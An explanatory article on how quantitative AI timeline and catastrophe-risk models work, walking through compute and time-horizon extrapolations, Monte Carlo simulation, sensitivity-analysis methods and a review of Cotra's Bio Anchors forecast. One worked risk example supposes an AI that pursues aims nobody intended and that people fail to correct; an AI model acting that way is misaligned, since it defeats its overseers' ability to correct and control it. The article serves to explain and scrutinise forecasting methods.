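# Which assumptions drive the conclusions of quantitative AI timeline and risk models

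## What do AI timeline and risk models calculate?

An AI timeline model calculates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. An AI risk model calculates how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, or how much money, time or economic growth people should give up to make one less likely. Research groups, economists and philosophers build both kinds, which are used alongside expert surveys and prediction markets. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI. Some of the numbers in the models come from records, such as how much computing power companies have used, but many others come from the modeller's own judgement.

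### From a threshold to a date

Most timeline models have a capability threshold, a present level and a growth path between them. A parent who wonders when a child will be tall enough for a roller coaster uses the same parts: the height on the sign, the child's height today and the centimetres the child gains in a year. Where the growing quantity doubles at a steady pace, the sum is short:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

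The logarithm simply counts the doublings that remain.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give one of the simplest examples in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. They forecast when AI will reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. They extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programming. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

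Forecasts from the same people vary with the threshold they are asked about. Sarma and colleagues cite a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116.

### What the models extrapolate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. AI companies have increased it by running more chips side by side, training for longer and buying faster processors. The research group Epoch AI publishes running estimates on its *Trends in AI* page, which it updated in November 2026. The group estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for the yearly growth.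 It also estimates that training one model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or five hundred trillion trillion.

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, so counting operations alone understates progress. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If algorithms now need half as many operations as they did on that date, the same training compute counts twice as much. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and that software efficiency grows fivefold a year at the start of 2026. Effective compute therefore grows thirteenfold a year at the start of 2026.

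The algorithmic part of that product depends on a test of capability. To claim that a new method halves the operations needed, a researcher has to show on such a test that the old and new models are equally capable. The AI Futures Project points out that effective compute is undefined until someone picks the test.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. For example, an AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. Its 80% time horizon is shorter, because it succeeds more reliably on shorter tasks. METR estimates time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures on the same tasks.

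METR (2026) describes an AI's time horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the AI works alone, since an AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a task that takes a person two hours several times faster than the person would. The newest measurements are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on those measurements, gives a horizon of about one human work week for recent models and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

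### From steps to a probability, and from a probability to a verdict

Many risk models calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a series of steps. The modeller lists events that must all happen for the catastrophe to occur, estimates the probability of each one given those before it, and multiplies the probabilities. A short chain for AI might be that developers build AI that could overpower people, the AI pursues aims that nobody intended, people fail to correct it, and the harm is catastrophic. With made-up probabilities of 80%, 40%, 50% and 50%, the product is 8%. If a separate and independent route, such as deliberate misuse, also has an 8% chance of leading to catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe by at least one route is about 15%.

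Other risk models take a probability of catastrophe as an input and weigh expected costs against expected benefits, where "expected" means multiplied by the chance of occurring. Take a bicycle worth €600 with a 5% chance of theft in a year. The expected loss is €30 a year, so a perfect lock that costs €20 a year is worth having and one that costs €40 is not. In the AI versions, a catastrophe replaces the theft, and safety research or a delay replaces the lock. The precaution is worth taking if

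reduction in probability × value of what the catastrophe would destroy > cost of the precaution

Any one input may have a break-even value, at which the conclusion changes. For the €40 lock, the break-even chance of theft is 6.7% a year.

Much of what an AI catastrophe would destroy lies in the future, so these models need a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a model reduces the weight of future benefits. Someone who values €105 in a year the same as €100 today discounts at 5%. Because the discount compounds, €100 fifty years away counts as about €9 today at 5% and about €61 at 1%. Many of the models also need a price for lives. They usually use the value of a statistical life, the sum a society pays per death avoided, which economists infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk.

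Risk models also use timeline forecasts, so uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive can make their risk estimates uncertain too. The probability of an AI catastrophe before 2040, for example, can be no higher than the probability that AI powerful enough to cause one exists before then. The case for delaying AI development also depends partly on how soon the technology would otherwise arrive.

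### Measured, judged and structural inputs

Measured inputs, such as past growth in training compute, come from records or experiments. They can still be imprecise, and Epoch AI's interval for compute growth runs from fourfold to sixfold. They also cover only the past, so projecting them forward requires judgement. METR's simpler model, for instance, assumes that compute growth slows after 2029.

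Judged inputs, also known as free parameters, are those that the modeller has to set because the available data do not fix them. One is the capability that counts as full automation of coding. Nobody has yet observed an Automated Coder, so no record shows what time horizon it would have. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one year because he was so impressed by one new model, Claude Opus 4.6. The parameters in METR's simpler model rest on assumptions that its author describes as "basically educated guesses", which he took from other timeline models and from asking around.

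Many inputs combine evidence with judgment. Kokotajlo puts present coding uplift at 2, drawing on three sources. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4. Another researcher's private estimate was 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole. Kokotajlo weighed these sources to reach 2, but someone else could reach 1.5 or 3 from the same evidence.

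Structural assumptions concern the form of the model rather than the value of a number in it. The 21-month wait in the coding example depends on exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and the wait falls to 18 months, with the same present level, threshold and first doubling time.

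METR's simpler model and the AI Futures Project's full model both use an S-shaped curve for the share of tasks that AI can do as it gets more capable, but the curves differ at the top. METR's curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, which is why the note's title gives a date for 99% automation. In the AI Futures Project's model, the curve for coding levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, so a capable enough AI can do all coding tasks. The two curves are hard to distinguish using only data from the lower part.

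Epoch AI makes the same distinction between structure and values in the documentation for GATE, its model of how AI investment and the automation of work reinforce each other. It describes GATE's outputs as forecasts conditional on both the specification (the structure) and the parameter values, and says they do not represent its own view of the future. Structure is easier to overlook than the values because it may not appear in a list of parameters.

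### What a Monte Carlo simulation covers

A modeller who is unsure of an input can give it a range of values instead of a single one. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer runs the model many times, drawing a new random value for each uncertain input from a probability distribution over its range. The answers from all the runs form a distribution too.

If an AI forecast has a median of 2032 and a 90th percentile of 2050, half of the model's runs reach the forecast milestone by 2032 and nine tenths reach it by 2050. A commute can be modeled the same way. Say a commuter leaves home at 8:00, waits up to 10 minutes for a bus, rides for 20 to 40 minutes and walks for 5. A computer draws a random wait and ride for each of 10,000 mornings, with every value in each range equally likely. She arrives by about 8:40 on half of those mornings (the median) and by about 8:49 on nine in ten (the 90th percentile).

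In the simulation she never arrives after 8:55, even over a million mornings, because the ranges don't include a bus strike. Extra runs smooth the curve but add no information about buses. The results also depend on how the inputs are linked. If rain lengthens both the wait and the ride, long waits and long rides fall on the same days, and very late arrivals are more common than they would be if the two were drawn separately.

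AI timeline and risk models have the same limits. The assumed inputs in METR's simpler model follow independent triangular distributions, in which values near the peak are the most likely and values outside the stated range are impossible. Modelers also choose the shape of each distribution, which can change the median even if the range stays the same. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* studies whether AI that improves AI software could set off ever faster progress. It uses a range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up from automating the research, with each doubling inside that range equally likely, so the median is 8. If every value from 2 to 32 were equally likely, the median would be 17.

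If a model's structure is wrong, every run repeats the error, so the spread of results understates the uncertainty. Some forecasters therefore widen the computed distribution by hand. In the August update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead's runs gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered his own figures to 60% and 80%. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from new METR estimates that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive of the group's August distributions had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Such an unlikely result can occur even if the model is right, but the group took it as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the fault in both its structure and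 its parameter values.

### The charge that any conclusion is possible

Because the modeller sets so many of the inputs, a sceptic may suspect that the modeller can get any answer they want. On this view, someone who expects powerful AI soon picks values that give an early date, someone who doubts it picks values that give a later one, and the equations make both dates look precise.

The charge mixes two questions: whether an analyst can get any output she wants by changing the inputs, and whether the input values she would need are defensible.

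Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output changes when its inputs or form change, needs only arithmetic here. Suppose an analyst wants the coding example to give ten years instead of 21 months. If she changes only the doubling time, she must raise it from 5 months to about 28. If she changes only the threshold, she must raise it from an uplift of 20 to about 17 million. Lowering only the present uplift to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, extends the wait to just 44 months or so.

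A user can choose inputs that produce the ten years she wants, but she then has to defend those inputs. A doubling time of 28 months is more than five times Kokotajlo's estimate. To defend it, she would need to argue that coding tools are about to improve far more slowly, which might be possible if, for example, investment collapsed. An uplift of 17 million is indefensible, because a programmer with that much help would do a year's work in about half a second, and her employer would have stopped needing human programmers long before uplift reached that level. The criticism is strong when an input greatly changes the output and the evidence allows a wide range of values for that input, which can be the case for some families of models but not others.

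| Model family | Question | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute models | When will there be enough effective compute to train an AI with a stated ability? | A date, or a distribution over dates |
| Task-length extrapolations | When will AI complete tasks of a stated human length? | A date, or a distribution over dates |
| Models of AI-assisted AI research | How fast does progress become once AI does part of the research? | A path of progress, and the time between milestones |
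| Step-by-step catastrophe models | How likely is an AI catastrophe? | A probability |
| Cost-benefit models of prevention | How much is a lower risk of extinction worth? | A sum of money, or a ratio of benefit to cost |
| Acceptable-risk models | How much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI? | A maximum probability |
| Launch-timing models | When should people build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human? | A date, or a length of delay |

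## How can one find out which input drives the answer?

A Monte Carlo simulation gives the spread of a model's answers, but the spread alone does not show which input causes it. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures the spread, from sensitivity analysis, which traces it back to the inputs. Modellers often confuse the two. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent reviewers run transparent sensitivity analyses of the most influential AI forecasting models.

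The main methods all work on a toy model with three inputs, which applies the earlier waiting-time formula to time horizons:

T = d × log₂(H* ÷ H₀)

Here T is the wait in months, d is the doubling time in months, H* is the time horizon at the threshold and H₀ is the horizon today. In the base case, H₀ is 1 hour, d is 6 months and H* is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time human work. Going from 1 hour to 2,000 hours takes almost exactly 11 doublings, so the wait is about 66 months.

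These round numbers are for practice and are not a forecast. With the recent figures of a 40-hour horizon (one work week) and a 3.6-month doubling time, the same formula gives about 20 months.

### One input at a time

The simplest test is to change one input and hold the others at their base values. Raising d from 4 to 8 months raises the wait from 44 to 88 months. A range like that is reasonable because *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a steady doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025, about twice the recent figure.

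If H* instead ranges from 167 hours (a month of work) to 20,000 hours (ten years of work), the wait ranges from 44 to 86 months. A 120-fold range in the threshold therefore matters about as much as a twofold range in the doubling time. This is because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, so multiplying the threshold by 120 adds only about seven doublings of six months each, whereas doubling d makes every doubling take twice as long.

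A tornado chart shows such results as horizontal bars, one per input, ordered from longest at the top to shortest at the bottom. The table gives the bars for the toy model, assuming H₀ ranges from half an hour to two hours.

| Input | Range | Wait in months | Length of bar | Elasticity at the base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time d | 4 to 8 months | 44 to 88 | 44 | 1 |
| Threshold H* | 167 to 20,000 hours | 44 to 86 | 41 | 0.13 |
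| Present horizon H₀ | 0.5 to 2 hours | 60 to 72 | 12 | −0.13 |

The last column gives elasticities, the percentage change in the output when an input rises by 1%. Elasticities have no units, so an input in months can be compared with one in hours, as Borgonovo (2022) explains in *Mind the Assumptions*. A 1% rise in d always lengthens the wait by 1%. The threshold's elasticity, found by differentiation, is 1 ÷ ln(H* ÷ H₀), which is 0.13 in the base case.

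Going by elasticities, the doubling time matters more than seven times as much as the threshold, yet their bars are nearly the same length. An elasticity compares equal percentage changes, but people are less sure of the threshold, which nobody knows to within even a factor of ten. Elasticities also hold only near the point where the analyst computes them. The threshold's elasticity is 0.20 at 167 hours and 0.10 at 20,000 hours.

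### What happens when inputs move together

The model's full range is wider than the longest bar in the tornado chart, which runs from 44 to 88 months. The wait is 30 months with a doubling time of 4 months and a threshold of 167 hours, and 114 months with a doubling time of 8 months and a threshold of 20,000 hours.

Raising d to 8 adds 22 months to the base case and raising H* to 20,000 adds 20, which brings the total to 108 months. Raising both together adds another 6 or 7 months, because the higher threshold requires extra doublings and each of those also takes longer. An analyst who changes one input at a time will miss this interaction.

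The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible input values as a cube with the base case at its centre. Changing one input at a time reaches no further than the middle of each face, so all the tested points lie within a ball that just touches the faces. The ball fills about half the cube with three inputs, but just under 0.25% of the ten-dimensional equivalent with ten. Everything outside the ball goes untested, including the corners, where several inputs are extreme at once. Those are often the cases people worry about.

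One-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model, in which each input adds its own fixed effect, but few models are linear. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. They suspect that researchers change one input at a time partly because it makes the cause of any change in the result obvious.

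### Plotting the median against one input

A modeller who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can get a better picture of an input's effect without any new runs. She sorts the runs by that input, divides them into groups and plots the median output of each group. The other inputs still vary within each group, so the plot does not depend on a single base case.

In the toy model, suppose the doubling time d is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8 months, the threshold is distributed evenly on a log scale from 167 to 20,000 hours, and H₀ stays at 1 hour. The median wait is then about 43 months for runs with d near 4 and about 87 months for runs with d near 8. The range of waits also widens, from 30–57 months near d = 4 to 59–114 months near d = 8. This widening is again due to the interaction between d and the threshold, and a plot of the medians alone would not show it.

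Borgonovo also recommends such plots for catching mistakes. If the median wait fell as the doubling time rose, the most likely explanation would be a sign error.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices give each input's share of the uncertainty in a model's output, measured as variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Hart and Gremaud (2018) set out the general method for independent inputs in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*. If the output is a product of two inputs, you can calculate the indices with a few lines of algebra.

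Write L for the number of doublings, so that T = d × L. Let the means of d and L be m₁ and m₂, and their variances v₁ and v₂. Now write d as m₁ + a and L as m₂ + b, where a and b are the deviations from the means and average zero. Multiplying out gives

T = m₁m₂ + m₂a + m₁b + ab

The first term is constant. The second varies only with d, the third only with L, and the fourth with both. Because a and b are independent and average zero, the varying terms are uncorrelated and their variances simply add:

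Var(T) = m₂²v₁ + m₁²v₂ + v₁v₂

The last term is the interaction. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance it contributes by itself, which for d is m₂²v₁ ÷ Var(T). Its total index also includes every interaction that involves it, so for d it is (m₂²v₁ + v₁v₂) ÷ Var(T).

With the distributions above, d has a mean of 6 and a variance of 1.33, and L has a mean of 10.8 and a variance of 3.97. The three terms come to about 157, 143 and 5, for a total of 305.

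| | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 51% | 53% |
| Threshold | 47% | 49% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction of about 2%.

An input's first-order index is the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned its true value. Learning the doubling time would cut the standard deviation of the wait (the square root of the variance) from 17.5 months to about 12. If all inputs cost the same to study, a research funder who wants a sharper forecast should therefore start with the one with the highest first-order index.

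The total index is used to decide which inputs to leave out. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) counts an input as having no influence only if its total index is close to zero. A low first-order index isn't enough. Suppose someone bets a random stake between €0 and €100 on a fair coin. Their average winnings are zero whatever the stake, so the stake has a first-order index of zero. But the stake affects how much they win or lose, and its total index is 25%.

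Interactions are small in the toy model because neither input varies much relative to its mean. They can be far larger in a model that multiplies a chain of probabilities. If each probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1, interactions would account for 14% of the variance with two steps and 57% with six. Interactions can matter even when their share of the variance is small. In Borgonovo's example, a formula for how much stock a firm should order, they made up only 1% of the variance but still mattered when he moved all three inputs from one end of their ranges to the other.

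Most models are too complicated for analysts to calculate the indices algebraically, so they estimate them from model runs. In the scheme that Hart and Gremaud describe, the computer draws two separate sets of N random input combinations, A and B. For each input, it then builds another set that copies A but takes that one input from B. Comparing this set with A shows the effect of changing only that input, which gives the total index. The set shares only that input with B, so comparing it with B gives the first-order index. With p inputs, this takes N × (p + 2) runs, or 120,000 runs for ten inputs and an N of 10,000. A simple formula can be run that many times easily, but a model that needs an hour per run would take 120,000 hours of computing time.

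### Why the ranges decide the ranking

All the results so far, apart from the elasticities, depend on the ranges that the analyst chose. The indices can turn round completely without any change to the formula:

| Range of d | Range of H* | First-order index of d | First-order index of H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 months | 167 to 20,000 hours | 51% | 47% |
| 4 to 8 months | 1,000 to 4,000 hours | 93% | 7% |
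| 5.5 to 6.5 months | 167 to 20,000 hours | 6% | 93% |

A ranking of inputs depends partly on what the analyst thinks she knows about each one. If one analyst feels sure about the threshold and another about the doubling time, each will conclude that the input she is less sure about drives the answer, even though both have done the sums correctly.

The shape of a distribution affects the indices as well as the median. If the ranges in the first row stay the same but every hour between 167 and 20,000 is equally likely, instead of every doubling, most of the draws land above 10,000 hours, where the logarithm is nearly flat. The threshold's first-order index drops from 47% to 21%, and the mean wait rises from 65 to 77 months.

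Paleari and Confalonieri (2016), in *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, measured this problem in a model of rice growth. They generated many alternative input distributions, mimicking the differences that would arise if modellers used different published values, and repeated the Sobol analysis for each. The top two inputs swapped places in 22% of cases, even though the model's behaviour changes little with its inputs and the field has published measurements to draw on. The range for an AI coding threshold is even more open to dispute.

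Hart and Gremaud's partial check needs no new runs of the model. They reweight the existing runs as if they had come from slightly different distributions and look at how far the indices move. The check doesn't cover values outside the original range, since there are no runs there to reweight.

### Break-even values and scenario discovery

Often the exact date matters less than whether it falls before or after some deadline. Suppose a government needs 48 months to put a safety measure in place and wants it ready before AI reaches the threshold. In the base case, the government has 18 months to spare. Break-even analysis calculates how far each input would have to change to eliminate that margin.

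Setting T to 48 and solving for one input at a time gives a doubling time of 4.4 months, a threshold of 256 hours or a present horizon of 7.8 hours. This requires no probability distribution, which helps when people disagree about the probabilities. They can argue about whether a doubling time below 4.4 months is plausible, a much narrower question than when powerful AI will arrive.

Break-even values calculated separately for each input, like other one-at-a-time tests, miss the effect of inputs changing together. A doubling time of 5 months looks safe on its own, and so does a threshold of 700 hours, but together they give a wait of 47 months and the measure comes too late. An analyst can draw the whole break-even curve, d × log₂(H* ÷ H₀) = 48, for two inputs but not for twenty.

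Scenario discovery, a method from work on decisions under deep uncertainty, avoids this problem. Deep uncertainty means that the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or probabilities. As the online guide *Scenario discovery* describes it, analysts first run the model with many combinations of inputs and mark the runs in which a plan fails. An algorithm then searches for simple limits on a few inputs that pick out the failures. One common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and removes thin slices of the input ranges until most of the remaining runs are failures.

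*A generalized many-objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (Kwakkel, 2018) lists three measures of a good result. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the limits. Density is the share of runs inside the limits that are failures. Interpretability is the number of inputs the limits restrict, and fewer is better.

In the toy model with the original ranges, the measure comes too late in about 18% of runs. The rule "doubling time under 5 months" has a coverage of 69% but a density of only 48%, so about half the runs it flags are false alarms. The rule "doubling time under 5.5 months and threshold under 1,000 hours" has a coverage of 71% and a density of 89%. It describes the danger much better, but adds one more condition to remember.

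No rule of this form can match the true boundary exactly, because the rule's limits form a rectangle and the boundary is a curve. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* tests algorithms on artificial problems with slanted, curved and fuzzy boundaries. An algorithm that can draw slanted boundaries did no better than the established ones. Scenario discovery doesn't need probabilities, but it does need a range for each input. If the analyst had never tried doubling times below 5.5 months, scenario discovery would not have found the 1,000-hour rule.

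### Comparing whole structures

The methods so far vary the numbers in a formula but keep the formula the same. To test a structural assumption, one has to write a second model and compare its results with those of the first. The table below shows this comparison for the toy model, where d is the length of the first doubling. All figures are waits in months.

| Form of growth | Base case | d from 4 to 8 months | H* from 167 to 20,000 hours |
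|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes equally long | 66 | 44 to 88 | 44 to 86 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 41 | 27 to 55 | 32 to 47 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 111 | 74 to 148 | 61 to 174 |

The assumed form of growth affects how the inputs rank in importance, as well as the predicted date. If growth speeds up, the last doublings are so short that a tenfold higher threshold hardly matters, and the doubling time has about twice the effect of the threshold. If growth slows down, the last doublings are the longest and the threshold matters most. Both versions of a model can fit the same early data, so a finding that the threshold is not very important may hold for only one of them.

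An analyst can also treat the form as one more uncertain input, a switch that each run sets at random. With equal chances for the three forms and the original ranges for the other inputs, the switch has a first-order index of 57%, compared with 17% for the threshold and 13% for the doubling time. The remaining 13% or so comes from interactions. The equal chances are a judgement too, and different weights would give different shares.

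Changing a model's structure can add new inputs. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute growth halves, the doubling time doubles. If a slowdown of that size begins after 24 months in the toy model, the wait increases from 66 months to 108. The date of the slowdown is now an important input, but no analysis of the original formula could have ranked it because the formula did not include it.

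An input that looks measured can also depend on structural assumptions. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with new statistical models, one of which predicts success on the tasks better overall than METR's method. An analyst who takes H₀ from METR's chart therefore also adopts METR's statistical model.

Even a long list of model structures includes only the forms that someone thought of. For example, if the time horizon levels off at 1,000 hours, AI never reaches the 2,000-hour threshold, but all three forms in the table give a finite wait for every doubling time and every threshold.

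## Which inputs set the date in models based on training compute?

Many compute-based forecasts build on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, known as Bio Anchors. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford enough training compute to produce transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

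For her forecast, she first estimated how many operations training would take with the algorithms of 2020, by comparison with the human brain. She then used trends in algorithms, computing prices and budgets to project the year in which somebody could pay for that many operations. In the earlier waiting-time formula, the first step supplies the threshold, and the second supplies the present level and the doubling time.

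### From a brain to a number of operations

Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She allowed a transformative model ten times as many, partly because the designs of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. Her formula for the neural-network versions of the forecast is

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points the model needs to learn from, and H is the length of each data point.

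She derived P from F. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input they process. She expected a transformative model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs a second, judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how quickly they react. A model that runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She centred her distribution on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain.

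Because P rises in proportion to F, the brain estimate enters the formula twice. Cotra set α at about 0.8, so a brain estimate ten times higher multiplies F by 10 and the data by about 6.3, which raises training compute about 63-fold. Training compute is more sensitive to F (elasticity 1.8) than to H (elasticity 1), but Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty because she found any value from one second to several years plausible.

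H is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process, on average, before it is clear whether a small change to it was an improvement. A model that learns to predict the next word gets a useful signal about once a second, while one that had to learn which research projects succeed might take years to get each signal. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* traces the discussion of AI horizons back to this idea. Effective horizon length describes the training, so it differs from METR's time horizon, which describes the tasks that a finished model can do.

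Cotra thought short horizons would be enough for a lot of valuable work, such as customer service calls and routine programming. She took long horizons seriously because a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection tuned over whole generations.

A reader's comment under Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the median in her report as 22 trillion data points. With that median and her central value of 10¹⁶ for F, the formula puts training at about 7 × 10³⁰ operations for a horizon of 32 seconds, 7 × 10³³ for about nine hours, and 7 × 10³⁶ for one year.

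Each of those steps multiplies the horizon by 1,000, which adds three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) to the compute requirement. The resulting delay depends on how fast effective compute grows. It is six years if effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) a year, and three years if it grows by a full order. Cotra's full range for H, from 1 second to 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), spans nine orders of magnitude, a difference of 18 years at the slower rate and 9 at the faster.

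### Six anchors and three trends

Cotra used six analogies with biology, the "anchors" of the report's title, and gave each a weight. Three of them use the formula above with short, medium and long horizons. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a long horizon, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The other two anchors count operations directly. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra added up what a brain computes from birth to age 32. For the evolution anchor, she added up what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons, assuming about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm. The anchors' weights sum to 90%, and she reserved the other 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

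Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, lists the medians and weights as well as the three trends that decide when each amount becomes affordable:

- Better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years.
- The price of computing halves about every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

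If better algorithms double effective compute every 2.5 years, these rates together make it grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. Cotra assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and buy 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The last column of the table gives the number of years from that starting point to each median.

| Anchor | Weight | Median requirement (operations) | Year affordable at Cotra's rates |
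|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2027 |
| Short horizon (1 to 1,000 seconds) | 15% | 10³² | 2037 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 2040 |
| Medium horizon (1,000 to 10⁶ seconds) | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2044 |
| Long horizon (10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds) | 20% | 10³⁷ | 2050 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2060 |

The short-horizon median is higher than the 7 × 10³⁰ of the worked example because Cotra gave less weight to the low end of her estimates. The dates are earlier than those of her full model because they leave out her ceilings on spending and progress. The full model gave a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

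The anchors span 13 orders of magnitude, but their weights have a fairly small effect on the date. In this simplified version, half the total weight lies at or below the medium-horizon anchor, so the median is 2044. Someone who distrusts long horizons might make a large change and move all 20 points from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one, but the median would become only four years earlier, 2040.

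David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticizes the report's "ecumenical" approach of mixing the anchors. Cotra treated the lifetime and evolution anchors as rival hypotheses, of which at most one is right, and so kept the whole range. If they were instead two noisy measurements of one quantity, combining them would give an answer in between, with less uncertainty than either.

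### What later data showed about the inputs

Some of Cotra's inputs held up very well. She projected training compute of 4 × 10²⁶ operations for 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a 2025 model. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits her with coming close on both spending and prices, and finds the main error in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the required compute would fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI later estimated a factor of 3.

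Cotra warned in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image recognition. They retrained the best models of 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 model, and found that the compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for transformative AI.

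That adjustment was only part of the mistake. A halving every 16 months is a factor of 1.7 a year, so using the paper's figure unadjusted would have closed less than a third of the gap (on a log scale) between her figure and a factor of 3. The rest of the error came from the choice of test. According to Alexander, later research found that measured algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 image classifier is an easy task, and most of the gains on it had already been made.

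In the simplified version above, changing only the algorithmic factor from 1.3 to 3, from 2020 onwards, moves the medium-horizon date from 2044 to 2032. Cotra also expected growth in physical compute to slow after 2025, to less than twofold a year. Alexander cites an Epoch AI figure of 3.6-fold. Using that figure but leaving the algorithmic factor at 1.3 gives 2036, and making both changes gives 2030. The error in the algorithmic factor is larger, but the error in compute growth is also too large to ignore.

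Faster growth also reduces how much disagreements about the compute requirement affect the forecast date. The dates for the short and long horizons are 13 years apart at Cotra's growth rates, but only about five years apart (2028 and 2033) at the later rates. Cotra called horizon length her biggest uncertainty, while Alexander writes that the differences between horizons matter very little compared with algorithmic progress. These statements are compatible because horizon length accounts for much of the spread in her forecast, while most of the error in its central estimate comes from the growth rate.

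The lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave 5% weight, has failed. At the later rates, developers passed its threshold of 10²⁸ effective operations around 2024, and transformative AI did not follow.

Alexander thinks METR's measurements also rule out the shortest effective horizon lengths, since AI already does tasks that take people seconds and has not transformed the world. That inference is weaker, because it treats effective horizon length and METR's time horizon as the same thing. A model can get most of its training from predicting the next word, which gives it a signal every second, and still complete tasks that take a person hours.

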